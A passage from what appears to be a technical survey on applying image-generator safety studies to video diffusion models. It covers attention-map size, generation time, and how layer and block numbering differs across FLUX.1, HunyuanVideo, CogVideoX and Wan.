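Video also makes some methods impractical. A 1024×1024 image in FLUX.1 has 4,096 tokens, so one head's full self-attention map has about 17 million entries. A five-second Wan clip has 75,600 tokens, so the same map has 5.7 billion entries and takes up 11 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Azam and colleagues' method would have to correct such a map for every head at every step. Correcting only the attention between the video and the prompt's words would be more realistic.

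Videos take much longer to generate than images. Yang and colleagues report 19 seconds per image for FLUX.1-dev on three graphics cards. HunyuanVideo at its highest quality takes about 50 minutes per video. A search with 64 attempts would therefore take 20 minutes with FLUX.1-dev and about 53 hours with HunyuanVideo. This slows down attackers, but it also limits research. Xue and colleagues generated 47,030 images to test each setting. Generating the same number of videos would take about four and a half years on one machine, which is why video studies use small clips and often only a few hundred prompts.

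### Why layer numbers don't match

Descriptions of a model's layers can differ even between two papers on the same image generator. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks, but Azam and colleagues reverse these numbers. Xue and colleagues steer single-stream block 37, which wouldn't exist if there were only 19 single-stream blocks.

Between models, the same number can refer to completely different operations.

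| Model | Structure | How the prompt enters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 | U-Net | Cross-attention to fixed text vectors |
| FLUX.1 | 19 double-stream blocks, then 38 single-stream | Joint attention |
| HunyuanVideo | 20 blocks with separate parameters, then 40 shared | Joint attention |
| CogVideoX-2B | 30 similar blocks | Joint attention |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 30 similar blocks | Cross-attention to fixed text vectors |

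Relative depth isn't a safe substitute either. The middle of a U-Net is its bottleneck, but a transformer has no bottleneck because it keeps the same number of tokens throughout. Transformers also differ from one another. The midpoint of FLUX.1 or HunyuanVideo is well inside the shared blocks, a position with no equivalent in Wan.

The most suitable video model for repeating an image-generator study depends on the study's method. HunyuanVideo is similar enough to FLUX.1 that researchers could repeat Xue and colleagues' comparison on it, with block 20 as the counterpart of FLUX.1's last double-stream block. Bae and colleagues' analysis suits Wan better, even though Wan uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, because every Wan block receives the same text vectors. In HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, the text vectors change from block to block, so a direction that represents nudity in the encoder's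 output may represent something else by block 10.
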